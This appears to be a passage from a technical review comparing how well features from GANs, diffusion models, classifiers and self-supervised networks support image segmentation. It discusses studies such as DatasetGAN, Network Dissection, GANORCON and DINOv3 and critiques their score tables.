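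Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues used the same filters as Voynov and colleagues but no encoder, so the filtered column is the fairest comparison. Their method scores higher on the three sets of everyday photographs, lower on birds and about the same on flowers. The large gain from adaptation on flowers comes from generating images more like the test photographs.

These scores are a poor measure of the accuracy of the original masks. Voynov and colleagues compared their masks for 100,000 generated images with those of U²-Net, a supervised network that finds the main object, and the IoU was only 0.41. Yet when they trained a UNet on U²-Net's masks for the same kind of images, its IoU changed little on two of the three test sets, from 0.684 to 0.674 on ECSSD and from 0.511 to 0.525 on DUTS. On DUT-OMRON it rose more, from 0.464 to 0.559. Voynov and colleagues conclude that the quality of the images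 limits the method more than the quality of the masks. They suspect that U²-Net does badly on distorted images. The UNet may also average out many of the errors in either set of masks. Measuring the accuracy of the latent direction's masks would require people to outline the objects in some of the generated images.

### Twelve generators with one search

Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues repeated their search on twelve GANs with the same settings, using only the lightening direction. For the three trained without class labels, the IoU on ECSSD was 0.663 for BigBiGAN, 0.412 for a GAN that conditions on clusters it finds itself, and 0.198 for an ordinary unconditional GAN. The nine trained with labels ranged from 0.204 to 0.432. Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues call the segmentation reasonable for all twelve. That seems generous for an IoU near 0.2, particularly because the search assumes that the object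 is in the middle. A mask that always marked the middle of the picture would be a useful baseline, but they do not report one.

Among nine GANs trained with labels, those with a lower FID tended to give more accurate segmentation. BigBiGAN is an exception, with a higher FID than BigGAN but a much higher IoU (0.663 against 0.424). The search may be partly responsible. Voynov and Babenko reached 0.648 with BigGAN using their own direction, so BigGAN's latent space contains a better direction than the one this search found. They also trained their UNet on selected classes, but that probably does not account for a difference of 22 points. A low score can therefore mean that the search failed, even if the generator separates objects from backgrounds.

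### Pixels that change colour together

In *Network-free, unsupervised semantic segmentation with synthetic images*, Feng, Gadde and colleagues segment images using only finished pictures, without a special direction or the internal features. They combine one face's early styles with the later styles of 50 other codes, which gives 50 pictures with nearly the same shapes in different colours. Each pixel then has a list of 150 colour values, and k-means groups pixels with similar lists.

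Suppose a sunlit sofa pixel has brightnesses of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 in three of the pictures, a shaded sofa pixel has 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5, and a wall pixel has 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2. In the first picture, the shaded sofa pixel has the same brightness as the wall pixel. Across all three pictures, its squared distance is 0.03 from the sunlit sofa pixel and 0.58 from the wall pixel, so k-means would group the two sofa pixels together.

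The method works because the feature maps that the later styles act on already differ between the sofa and the wall. The later styles treat every position alike, so without that difference they could not give the two different colours. In a face generator with 18 style inputs, Feng and colleagues usually keep the first eight, which cover the grids up to 32 × 32. Clustering and few-shot decoders also gave the clearest segments at about that resolution.

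On 500 generated faces, Feng and colleagues measured how the mIoU for person and background depends on the cutoff, using four clusters:

| Style inputs kept | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mIoU | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

If too few styles stay fixed, the shapes change as well, and the same pixel no longer shows the same part in every picture. The pictures hardly differ when too many stay fixed, so the last column is a rough estimate of how well k-means does with the face's ordinary colours. Mixing the styles adds almost 20 points to that score.

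In the main test on generated faces, the method reached an mIoU of 0.80, compared with 0.78 for DatasetGAN's decoder trained on 16 labelled faces and 0.88 for Labels4Free's mask network. On face photographs, which Feng and colleagues first passed through GAN inversion, the method scored 0.86, DatasetGAN 0.80 and Labels4Free 0.86. These are good results for a method that trains no network, although Labels4Free's trained network still does better on generated faces.

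To pick out the person in a face picture, Feng and colleagues choose the clusters nearest the middle. For most other images, they treat the clusters in the corners as background. In pictures with several objects, they first use GLIP, a supervised object detector, to draw a box around each object, then cluster the pixels inside the box. On horses, this gave an mIoU of 0.77, compared with 0.62 for Labels4Free, which apparently ran without the boxes. In living rooms, the detector also supplies the names of the objects, and the IoU ranged from 0.88 for sofas to only 0.14 for coffee tables. The published mIoU for coffee tables is higher, at 0.55, because it averages in the score for the background.

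## How generator features compare with those of classifiers and other recognition networks

Feng and colleagues needed a separate recognition network to find and name the objects in a living room. Recognition networks also compute feature maps, and comparing these with a generator's features can show whether readable segments come from learning to generate images or from learning about images more generally.

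### What each task requires

An image classifier returns one label for a whole photograph. A kitchen is still a kitchen if the stove moves from left to right, so training does little to make the network preserve position. The architecture often discards position too. VGG-16, a common classifier, takes in 224 × 224 pixels and has only a 14 × 14 grid in its last convolution layers. ResNet-50, another classifier, averages each channel over all positions just before it computes the label. If a channel has the values 0, 0, 8 and 0 at four positions, the average is 2, and it would still be 2 if the 8 were at any other position.

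A generator starts with a coarse grid and has to give every pixel a colour. If it puts the edge of a stove in the wrong place, the discriminator can use the flaw to reject the image. One would therefore expect a generator's features to encode position and outline more reliably than a classifier's.

This argument is only about what each task requires, and a network can learn more than that, so the features have to be compared by measurement. Outlines may help a classifier tell a cup from a bowl, and every layer before the final averaging still has a spatial grid.

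### Object channels in scene classifiers

The method of matching channels to objects began with classifiers. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared every channel of a layer with 1,197 visual concepts in already labeled photographs. They turned each channel into a mask by keeping the highest 0.5% of its values, and counted a match if the IoU between the mask and the concept's labeled region was above 0.04.

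In AlexNet, a classifier with five convolution layers, channels in the first two layers mostly matched colours and textures, while most object and part channels were in the fifth. Networks trained to recognise scenes had more object channels than networks trained on ImageNet's object labels. Bau and colleagues suggest this is because a scene consists of several objects, so detecting them helps to identify it. Networks trained without labels, for example by colouring grey photographs or putting video frames in order, had many texture channels but few object channels.

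In the 2017 study, Bau and colleagues also tested whether the matches depend on the particular channels a network uses. They applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolution layer, so that each new channel was a weighted sum of all the old ones. The rotation loses no information, because reversing it restores the original features, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching channel fell by 80%.

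The same rotation has no effect on what a linear probe can achieve. If T is the probe's table of weights, x a feature vector and Q the rotation, then

(TQᵀ)(Qx) = Tx

so a probe with the weights TQᵀ gives exactly the same scores on the rotated features. Matching measures how a network distributes information among its channels, and a probe measures whether the information is available in linear form. Two networks can differ greatly on the first measure and not at all on the second.

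In a 2020 study, Bau and colleagues applied the same matching procedure to a classifier (a VGG-16 trained to distinguish 365 kinds of scene) and a generator (a ProgressiveGAN trained on kitchens). For each network, the table shows the matches in the layer with the most object classes.

| | Classifier, last convolution layer | Generator, fifth layer |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 14 × 14 | 16 × 16 |
| Channels | 512 | 512 |
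| Objects | 51 | 19 |
| Parts | 22 | 41 |
| Materials | 12 | 1 |
| Colours | 8 | 6 |

The classifier's larger number of objects means little, because the classifier was trained on 365 kinds of scene, which contain far more kinds of object than the kitchens the generator was trained on. The published text also seems to compare a count of classes for the classifier with a count of channels for the generator.

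The balance between objects and parts is more informative. The classifier matches more objects than parts, while the generator matches more parts than objects. Even two layers earlier, where the classifier's part count peaks, it has 25 parts and 28 objects. Many of these "parts" are again only halves of objects, such as the top of a stove. Generating an image requires that kind of positional information, but assigning a scene label does not. This fits the argument about the two tasks, although one network of each kind is not enough to confirm it.

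Object channels are most common in the classifier's last convolutional layers, close to the label output. In the generator, they are most common in the middle layers, between those that set the coarse layout and those that add fine texture.

Neither the generator nor the scene classifier learned from object labels. The classifier's scene classes include airfields and hangars but not airplanes, yet its channel 150 matches airplanes with an IoU of 0.09. Bau and colleagues also tested this channel on ImageNet, which has two airplane classes. A threshold on the channel's highest value separated these from the other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Object channels can therefore emerge without object labels in classifiers as well as in GANs, although the classifier did learn from scene labels.

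### Switching channels off in a classifier

To test whether the classifier uses its object channels, Bau and colleagues set some of them to zero and measured how well it could still tell one kind of scene from all the others. The four channels that mattered most for recognizing ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Channels removed from the last convolution layer | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
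|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Random guessing would give 50% in the first column and 0.27% in the second. Removing 20 channels thus almost eliminates the network's ability to recognise ski resorts but hardly affects its recognition of other scenes. The same happened across all 365 classes, where removing the 20 most important channels for a class lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average.

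In the church generator, by comparison, removing 20 tree channels left almost half of the tree pixels. Bau and colleagues chose the classifier's channels by how much each one affected accuracy, but they chose the tree channels by their IoU with trees, which is a less direct guide to their effect. The difference in results therefore does not mean that the classifier concentrates its information in fewer channels.

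The generator's tree channels affect a particular region of the picture, but the classifier's output has no regions. The classifier's drop in accuracy shows that the label depends on the snow and mountain channels, but it might depend only on how much snow there is. Shuffling the values among positions within those channels would show whether their layout matters.

In both the generator and the classifier, a channel can have a high value when the object it represents is not in the picture. Bau and colleagues altered a photograph of a ski resort very slightly so that the classifier would label it a bedroom. The values of the snow and mountain channels fell, and those of the bed and sofa channels rose in places where there was no furniture. Similarly, high values in the generator's door channels had not produced a door in the sky.

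### Channels that match across networks

Both of these studies depend on a list of human concepts. In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues compared channels with each other instead, using three GANs (BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN-XL) and five recognition networks. One of the five learned from class labels and another, CLIP, from captions. The other three learned from images alone: two versions of DINO, and MAE, which learns by filling in missing patches. The procedure has six steps:

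1. Generate 1,600 images with a GAN and record all its channels.
2. Pass the same images through a recognition network and record its channels.
3. For each pair of channels, one from each network, enlarge the smaller map to the size of the larger and calculate their correlation over all positions in all images.
4. Keep a pair only if each channel is among the other's five most correlated channels.
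5. Repeat this with the other recognition networks and keep the generator channels that have a partner in every one.
6. Group generator channels that are also close matches for each other.

The correlation between generator channel a and recognition channel b is

Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(b − b̄)²)

where ā and b̄ are the channels' averages. It ignores differences in scale. If a has the values 0, 0, 4 and 4 at four positions and b has 10, 12, 30 and 28, the correlation is 0.99, although the numbers look quite different.

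For a typical dataset, this gave about 50 concepts. For pictures of people holding a tench, a kind of fish, the concepts included the fish, the person's head, hand and shirt, and contours, shading and skin tone. Because the correlation compares positions as well as images, a recognition network can match a generator's head channel only if one of its own channels has high values where the head is. The networks evidently keep some information about position in their inner layers, even if they lose it later.

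Fifty concepts is few for a generator with thousands of channels, even though one concept can cover several channels. Step 4 also ranks the correlations without requiring a minimum, so weakly correlated channels can still be matched. In one picture of a dog with its mouth closed, matched channels in StyleGAN-XL and DINO both had high activations where the tongue would have been. The channels may partly respond to the surroundings in which a tongue usually appears.

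Dravid and colleagues used the matches to improve GAN inversion, the search for a latent code that reproduces a given photograph. They looked for a code that also gave the generator's matched channels the same pattern as the recognition networks' channels. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, this raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of how closely the pixels agree, from 13.99 to 15.42. The reconstructions were still rough, but the recognition networks' channels helped StyleGAN-XL put things in the right places. When the researchers matched the channels but not the pixels, a generator of cats could copy the pose of a dog.

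### Shared channels in larger networks

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, counted such matches in vision networks with about 80 million to 5 billion weights, and in language models. Their image generators were one-step diffusion models, so the results may not hold for GANs. They used 50,000 images and a stricter rule, under which each neuron had to be the other's single best match. (A neuron here plays the part of a channel.)

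The number of shared neurons grew in proportion to N^α, where N is the total number of neurons and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. With α = 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so their share of the total falls by 60%. Untrained networks had very few matches, and the number did not grow steadily with size, so the matching procedure alone does not produce the trend.

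The shared neurons also became more selective. GPT-5.4, a language model that accepts images, examined the 20 images that most strongly activated each neuron in a series of CLIP-type networks, and judged whether they had a single visual feature in common. As the networks grew, the proportion of neurons that passed this test rose among shared neurons and fell among the rest.

Dravid and colleagues attribute the pattern to competition among features for a limited number of neurons. They assume that the importance of the r-th most important feature is proportional to r^−β, with β greater than 1. A network benefits most when important features each have their own neuron and less important ones share neurons. In this model, the number of features with their own neuron grows as N^(1/β), so an α between 0.5 and 0.7 corresponds to a β between about 1.4 and 2.

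If large GANs follow the same pattern, single channels will account for a shrinking part of what their features encode.

### From a classifier's last layer to a latent code

In *Linking in Style*, Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube looked for a connection between an entire generator and an entire classifier. They used StyleGAN-XL to generate 5,000 images for each of several ImageNet classes and passed the images through ResNet-50. They fitted a linear regression to predict an image's latent code w from the 2,048 activations in the classifier's next-to-last layer. When they fed the predicted code back into the generator, it produced an image much like the original.

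A linear map can work this well only if the two spaces are organised similarly. In a separate test, k-means recovered the classes about equally well from both spaces. Increasing one of the classifier's 2,048 numbers and generating the corresponding image sometimes produced a specific change, such as longer ears or legs.

However, the map provides little evidence about segmentation, because both representations it connects describe the image as a whole. The method did not work with vision transformers, another kind of recognition network. Wehrheim and colleagues attribute this to the transformers' features, which, unlike w, describe separate regions of the image.

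The evidence for the map is also limited, because the main comparison of images used distances between features of MoCo v2. This network is trained to give similar features to different crops of one photograph, so the distances may not reflect a change in an object's position. The baseline was randomly selected images. Other images of the same class would have shown more clearly how much the map recovers beyond the class.

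The researchers used the generator to produce the masks they needed to measure changes in ears and legs. They labelled five StyleGAN-XL images for each of a few classes and trained a small convolutional decoder on the generator's features. The decoder also worked on similar classes they had not labelled, such as other breeds of dog. This extends the few-shot results to a generator that covers all of ImageNet.

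### Features from other training tasks

Tritrong and colleagues made a more direct comparison for faces by training the same kind of decoder on features from five networks that had learned other tasks from 160,000 photographs. The table gives the weighted IoU over ten classes, in percent.

| Training task | 1 labelled face | 5 labelled faces | 10 labelled faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating faces (StyleGAN2) | 77.9 | 83.9 | 85.2 |
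| Drawing the edges in a photograph | 48.9 | 67.2 | 70.3 |
| Colouring a grey photograph | 49.1 | 55.5 | 66.1 |
| Compressing and reconstructing a photograph (VAE) | 51.6 | 58.4 | 65.5 |
| Putting shuffled pieces in order (jigsaw) | 41.6 | 54.9 | 60.4 |
| Smoothing a photograph while keeping its edges | 29.2 | 45.3 | 54.5 |

With one labelled face, StyleGAN2's features score higher than any of the other networks' features do with ten. Some of the other networks' failures are easy to connect to their training tasks. The colouring network's features did not separate the nose from the face, which colouring does not require because the two have the same colour. The edge network often missed the outline of the nose, and its features also segmented noses poorly.

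The networks for edges, colouring and smoothing used Pix2Pix, a GAN that turns one image into another. Like StyleGAN2, they were trained with a discriminator, so adversarial training alone cannot explain StyleGAN2's lead. StyleGAN2 may do better because it produces a whole face from a latent code, but its architecture and training photographs also differ from those of the other networks. None of the five was an ordinary classifier or a strong self-supervised network, which learns to recognise images without labels.

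### Copying the generator's features into a recognition network

Galeev and colleagues took a different approach with LayerMatch. They trained a recognition network called HRNet to look at a generated image and predict the StyleGAN2 feature maps that had produced it. The loss has two parts:

L = L_match + L_rec

L_match is the squared difference between the real and predicted feature maps. L_rec measures the difference between the original image and the one the generator produces when the prediction replaces one layer's map. After this training, HRNet learns to segment labelled photographs in the usual way. It needs no inversion because it takes photographs as input.

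All the networks in the comparison started from ImageNet-trained weights, so the experiment measures what LayerMatch adds to them. With 1/512 of the CelebAMask-HQ labels (roughly 60 faces), the mIoU over 19 classes was 0.67 with LayerMatch and 0.62 without it. Two semi-supervised methods that used the same unlabelled photographs reached 0.62 and 0.63.

Most of that gain comes from one class, eyeglasses, whose IoU rose from 0.01 to 0.68, adding 3.5 points to the mean. The average over the other 18 classes rose by only about 1.5 points, and hats and necklaces scored zero with every method.

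On churches, LayerMatch was ahead only when at most 1/512 of the photographs had labels. Galeev and colleagues suggest that the church generator may not be good enough, or that the labels, which came from a pretrained segmenter, may be unreliable. HRNet's weights also continue to change while it learns to segment, so the experiment shows that generator features are a useful starting point for training, but not how easily a classifier could extract segments from them.

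### StyleGAN against a contrastive network

The closest thing to an equal contest comes from Saha, Cheng and Maji (2021), in *GANORCON*. They compared StyleGAN with MoCo v2, which uses contrastive learning. For each photograph x, the program makes an altered copy x⁺, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and minimises

−log( exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)) / Σᵢ exp(f(x)·f(xᵢ)) )

where f(x) is the network's output and the sum covers the copy and many other images. The loss is low when a photograph's output resembles that of its own copy more than those of other photographs. This requires no labels, but it also gives the network no reason to include the position of a nose in its output.

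Saha and colleagues used a ResNet-50 for MoCo, stacked its feature maps as DatasetGAN does with StyleGAN's, and trained classifiers on DatasetGAN's labelled images. They tested each method in two ways. In the direct test, MoCo takes the photograph as input, while StyleGAN needs GAN inversion. In the indirect test, each method labels 10,000 images, and a DeepLabV3 network trained on them segments the test photographs. The table gives the mIoU in percent when the classifiers use one pixel at a time.

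| Test photographs | StyleGAN, direct | MoCo, direct | StyleGAN, indirect | MoCo, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 34 parts | 43.0 | 51.6 | 53.7 | 53.4 |
| Faces, 8 parts | 63.3 | 68.7 | 69.7 | 70.5 |
| Cars, 20 parts | 51.5 | 61.4 | 68.4 | 67.9 |
| Cats, 16 parts | 15.9 | 29.0 | 30.8 | 30.5 |

MoCo does much better than the GAN in the direct test, at least partly because of inversion errors. When Saha and colleagues shifted some faces to one side, inversion turned the heads instead of moving them, while MoCo's masks moved with the faces.

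In the indirect test, MoCo and StyleGAN features score within a point of each other in every row, which is a tie because each row has only 10 to 50 test photographs. Saha and colleagues conclude that contrastive features consistently do better, but that conclusion depends on giving MoCo a convolutional decoder, which DatasetGAN's classifiers lacked. The decoder raised MoCo's indirect scores on three of the four tests. MoCo also learned its face features from CelebAMask-HQ, the source of the test photographs for the eight-part faces. In the indirect test, MoCo's features were used to label real photographs, while StyleGAN's were used to label generated ones.

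Their more modest conclusion, that GAN features offer no significant advantage, is well supported. MoCo also trained about seven times faster, by their rough estimate. MoCo's training task rewards ignoring position, so its success counts against the idea that only a task like image generation leads to detailed features.

Saha and colleagues also kept the ResNet-50 architecture fixed and changed its training. These are direct scores on the faces with 34 parts.

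| Training | One pixel at a time | Convolutional decoder |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, with class labels | 18.9 | 25.5 |
| ImageNet, MoCo | 46.5 | 48.3 |
| Faces from StyleGAN's training set, MoCo | 50.2 | 51.3 |
| Faces from CelebAMask-HQ, MoCo | 51.6 | 54.1 |

The first two networks have the same architecture and learned from the same photographs, so the class labels seem to have made the features much worse for this purpose. This is the best evidence here that a classifier discards details it doesn't need to predict its labels. But the gap is surprisingly large, and the decoder's training settings may have suited MoCo's features better.

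This seems to contradict the 2017 study by Bau and colleagues, in which networks trained with labels had more object channels than self-supervised ones. The self-supervised methods of that time were weaker, and the number of matching channels does not measure how well a decoder can use all of them. Parts of a face are also finer than the whole objects that helped to identify scenes.

When Saha and colleagues trained MoCo on StyleGAN's images instead of photographs, its score fell from 51.6 to 38.7 on faces and from 61.4 to 42.7 on cars. They suspect that generated images contain small artefacts that make them easy to tell apart, so the network can minimise its loss without learning about parts.

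### Segmentation with DINO features

Self-supervised networks have improved since MoCo v2 (2020). The leading family is DINO, whose networks learn to give matching outputs for different views of one photograph. The evaluation in *DINOv3* (2025) includes a linear probe like Xu and Zheng's, which labels each patch of the image. A 512 × 512 photograph split into patches of 16 × 16 pixels gives a 32 × 32 grid, about the resolution at which GAN features separate parts best. The test datasets include ADE20K and Cityscapes, whose scenes are far more varied than those a single GAN usually generates.

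Developers also use these features much as they use a generator's. *SegDINO* (2025) describes a method that trains only a light decoder on stacked feature maps from several DINOv3 layers. *INSID3* (2026) describes one that needs no decoder or additional training, and segments a new photograph by comparing the photograph's DINOv3 features with those of one labelled example. Accuracy on everyday photographs dropped significantly when the researchers replaced DINOv3's features with those of DINOv2, Stable Diffusion or other large networks, even after they had adjusted the settings.

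Developers usually fine-tune the network itself to get the highest accuracy. The system in *dinov3.seg* (2026), which accepts class names as text, was trained on 118,000 labelled photographs. It reaches an mIoU of 42.2% on the 150 classes of ADE20K and 64.3% on a set with 59 classes. Training changed the network's weights, so these scores do not measure the original features.

On the part-segmentation tests where GANs once led, Dai and colleagues' method, which combines DINOv2 and Stable Diffusion, did better with one labelled image than Tritrong and colleagues' did with ten. The newer method had one advantage, since its networks were trained on far larger and more varied collections of images. A fair test would train a DINO network and a StyleGAN2 on the same 70,000 faces and use the same decoder for both. It would also need to score StyleGAN2's features without inversion, for example by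 having people label generated faces and testing both networks on them.

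## Whether diffusion models and other generators show the same thing

The readable segments in StyleGAN2 could come from training against a discriminator or from learning to generate images by any method. Diffusion models help distinguish these explanations because the network that produces the image learns without a discriminator.

### Putting a photograph into a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the program mixes a photograph x₀ with random noise ε, and the network has to predict the noise from the mixture:

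x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

As the step number t rises, ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so x_t goes from an almost clean photograph to almost pure noise. To generate a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes the noise a little at a time.

The input to a diffusion model's network is always a picture with some noise. To get features for a real photograph, researchers can add noise to it, run the network once and record the feature maps. This avoids the GAN inversion that StyleGAN2 needs.

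### DatasetGAN's decoder on diffusion features

*Label-Efficient Semantic Segmentation with Diffusion Models* (Baranchuk, Rubachev and colleagues, 2021) applied this procedure to diffusion models of faces, bedrooms, cats and horses. The networks are UNets, which shrink the image to a coarse grid and then enlarge it in 18 decoder blocks. The researchers first trained a small classifier on each block at each noise level. The middle blocks at low noise were the most informative. Coarser blocks were better for large classes and finer blocks for small ones, much as in StyleGAN.

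The main test used blocks 5, 6, 7, 8 and 12, counting from the coarsest, at diffusion steps 50, 150 and 250, which gave 8,448 numbers per pixel. Ten small classifiers then voted on each pixel's class, as in DatasetGAN. Doubling the classifiers' width or depth made no difference, but there is no score for a linear classifier.

The table gives the mIoU in percent on photographs, averaged over five runs with 20 to 40 labelled images per category. SwAV learns to give matching outputs for different views of a photograph, and MAE learns to fill in missing patches. Both were trained on the same photographs as the diffusion models. "Synthetic dataset" means DatasetGAN's method of training DeepLabV3 on generated images and their predicted labels.

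| Features | Route to photographs | Bedrooms | Faces | Cats | Horses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Direct | 49.4 | 59.1 | 53.7 | 65.0 |
| MAE | Direct | 45.0 | 58.8 | 52.4 | 63.4 |
| SwAV | Direct | 42.4 | 56.9 | 45.1 | 54.0 |
| StyleGAN2 | Inversion | 13.9 | 51.7 | 21.4 | 17.7 |
| Diffusion | Synthetic dataset | 47.9 | 56.0 | 47.6 | 60.8 |
| StyleGAN2 | Synthetic dataset | 31.3 | 57.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 |

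Diffusion and StyleGAN2 are about equal on faces when both use synthetic datasets. Diffusion leads by 11 to 17 points on the other categories. StyleGAN2's features may be worse there, but its images of cats, horses and bedrooms are also less realistic, which makes them poorer training data.

To separate the two causes, Baranchuk and colleagues trained the diffusion decoder on labelled GAN images and tested it directly on photographs. It scored 43.3 on bedrooms, 41.1 on cats and 60.0 on horses, still 12.0, 4.6 and 14.6 points above DatasetGAN. They conclude that diffusion features carry more information about the classes. However, DatasetGAN's score also depends on a second network trained on thousands of GAN images, and the diffusion decoder was tested without that step. A cleaner test would use the diffusion decoder to label the same GAN images and then train DeepLabV3 on them.

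MAE comes close to diffusion on everything except bedrooms, so neither a discriminator nor step-by-step denoising is necessary for features of this quality. SwAV, which is not trained to reproduce pixels, scores 2 to 11 points below diffusion. Its architecture also differs, so the training goal may not explain the whole gap.

### Moving an object by changing its features

Chen and colleagues used linear probes to separate the main object from the background in Stable Diffusion, then tested whether the model uses the directions the probes found. Xu and Zheng did not run such a test on a GAN. Chen and colleagues shifted the object's mask by 90 to 120 pixels in each direction. In the first five of 15 denoising steps, they adjusted the features until the probe's output matched the shifted mask, then let the model finish the picture. They kept the prompt, the starting noise and the network's weights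 the same.

The object usually moved. The median Dice score between the shifted mask and the object in the new picture was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the baseline. Stable Diffusion therefore uses these features to place objects.

The features also form early. The probe reached a Dice score of 0.84 by step 5, when the picture still looked like noise to a person. Baranchuk and colleagues, by contrast, found little information in the features at high noise. The difference may arise because they added fresh noise to a finished photograph, which destroys part of its layout, whereas in Chen and colleagues' experiment the starting noise and the prompt already determined the final picture. Chen and colleagues' task of separating one object from its background is also easier than labelling 34 parts of a face, as Baranchuk and colleagues did.

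### Fine-tuning on furniture and cars

In *gen2seg*, Khangaonkar and Pirsiavash (2026) asked whether a generator that learns to outline a few kinds of object can then outline others. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 and MAE for instance segmentation, which separates individual objects, such as two neighbouring chairs, without naming them. The 86,000 training images were computer-generated, and only indoor furnishings and cars had masks.

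The network learns to paint each object in one colour. Its loss is

L_var + 300 · L_sep + 300 · L_mean

L_var penalises colour variation within an object. L_sep penalises pixels outside the object that have its colour, and L_mean penalises objects whose average colours are similar. At test time, the user marks one point on an object, and the mask consists of the pixels with a similar colour.

The table gives the mIoU in percent with one marked point. The everyday photographs come from COCO and exclude the categories used in fine-tuning. SAM was trained on 1.1 billion masks. MAE-H is a larger version of MAE-B, and DINO-B is about the same size as MAE-B.

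| Test images | SAM | Stable Diffusion | MAE-H | MAE-B | DINO-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday, large objects | 57.0 | 57.6 | 50.0 | 44.6 | 35.0 |
| Everyday, medium objects | 59.5 | 38.8 | 23.2 | 17.8 | 11.0 |
| Everyday, small objects | 56.9 | 8.5 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Paintings | 50.2 | 48.2 | 40.3 | 34.3 | 29.4 |
| First-person views | 56.4 | 40.0 | 31.9 | 28.9 | 14.8 |
| Thin structures, such as wires | 16.8 | 51.4 | 34.9 | 31.1 | 27.4 |
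| Luggage X-rays | 44.2 | 30.9 | 24.1 | 21.6 | 14.9 |

Stable Diffusion matches SAM on large objects and does far better on thin structures, but it misses most small objects, probably in part because it was fine-tuned at a lower image resolution. It still scored 47.6 on large objects of other kinds when fine-tuned on masks of only books, chairs, lamps, tables and pillows. Those masks could hardly have taught it the outline of a horse, so much of this ability must come from pretraining.

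Khangaonkar and Pirsiavash argue that such generalisation is specific to generative models. MAE-B beats DINO-B in every row, and both were trained on ImageNet photographs without labels. But MAE kept the decoder from its pretraining, while DINO has no decoder, so they attached Stable Diffusion's image decoder to it through a new layer. They also used the original DINO, which is much weaker than DINOv3. Another baseline, SimpleClick, starts from an MAE encoder but scored at most 2.4 on any test set. Generative pretraining of the encoder is evidently not enough if the part that draws the mask learns only from furniture and cars.

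Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, so its results are also weaker evidence about the original features than those of a frozen probe. In a test with MAE-H, the score on large objects was 50.0 when the whole network was fine-tuned, 36.4 when only the last layer and the output were trained, and 19.6 when only a linear output was trained. On medium objects, the linear output scored just 2.7.

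These low scores are consistent with Xu and Zheng's results, because a direction for "chair" in the features is enough to label every chair pixel but cannot distinguish one chair from another. The experiment shows that pretraining makes instance segmentation easy to learn, but most of the accuracy comes from changing the weights.

### Masks from text-to-image models

Text-to-image models can be tested for this without further training. At each position in the image, the network computes attention weights, which determine how much each word of the prompt influences that position. If "cat" has the largest weight there, the test labels the position as cat.

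*Making Training-Free Diffusion Segmentors Scale with the Generative Power* (Meng, Xu et al., 2026) compared four frozen generators on photographs from Pascal VOC. Simply averaging the network's attention maps gave poor masks. The researchers got better ones by giving more weight to the maps that contribute most to the image and ignoring tokens that do not stand for an object. The table gives the mIoU in percent.

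| Generator | Plain average | Improved method |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 44.3 | 60.7 |
| PixArt-Sigma | 45.2 | 63.6 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 51.1 | 65.6 |
| Flux | 55.7 | 70.7 |

The improved method adds about 15 to 18 points without changing any generator, so a low score can result from the method used to extract the mask. *MAVISEG* (Chakraborty, Che and colleagues, 2026) gained another 4 points on average over an existing method for frozen transformers by combining several noise levels and sharing scores between positions with similar features.

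Unlike a GAN probe, these methods use a prompt that names the classes in the image, so the network has to locate them but not work out which ones are present. Meng and colleagues used GPT-4o to list the objects in each photograph for the prompt, while *Seg4Diff* (2025) used the correct class names.

*Semantic Prism* (Cai, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also extracts masks from a frozen generator, but only after adapting it on 2,975 labelled street photographs from Cityscapes. The adapted generator produces a map that shows each class in a fixed colour, and assigning each pixel to the class with the nearest colour gives an mIoU of 60.7%. A small network then corrects the result using the photograph, the map and some of the generator's features, raising the mIoU to 72.1%.

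Little of that gain comes from the features. In a controlled comparison, a correcting network of the same size reached 69.8% without them and 71.4% with them. The features come from the encoder that compresses the photograph, not from the part that removes noise. *Semantic Prism* is a useful way to turn a generator into a segmenter but weak evidence that segmentation emerges without labels.

### Training goal, architecture, scale and text

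Diffusion models can process a photograph directly because of their training goal, and this ability accounts for much of their practical advantage over GANs. In Baranchuk and colleagues' experiment, StyleGAN2 scored 17 points higher on bedrooms using a synthetic dataset than using inversion, so the inversion score greatly understates what StyleGAN2's features contain.

The quality of the features does not follow from the training goal alone. Ji, Martens and Lucey (2026), in *Should We Skip Diffusion?*, trained several diffusion transformers on ImageNet and fitted linear probes to the frozen features. Each network has an encoder, which extracts features, and a decoder, which uses them to remove noise. Two versions divided the same 24 blocks differently:

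| Encoder and decoder blocks | Skip connections in the encoder | FID | mIoU on Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 4 | Yes | 8.98 | 50.5 |
| 12 and 12 | Yes | 8.82 | 39.0 |
| 12 and 12 | No | 7.68 | 57.0 |

The first two networks generate images of nearly equal quality, but their segmentation scores differ by 11.5 points. In the third network, Ji and colleagues removed the skip connections, which add a block's input to its output and so carry fine detail past the block. They also changed the starting weights and combined features from all the encoder's blocks for the decoder. Making only the other two changes to the first network lowered its score to 43.1, so removing the skip connections probably explains the third network's improvement. Comparing one GAN with one diffusion model therefore cannot isolate the effect of adversarial training.

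*Gen4U* (2026) reports that linear probes miss information in the deep blocks of video generators at low noise, though more complex probes can still recover it.

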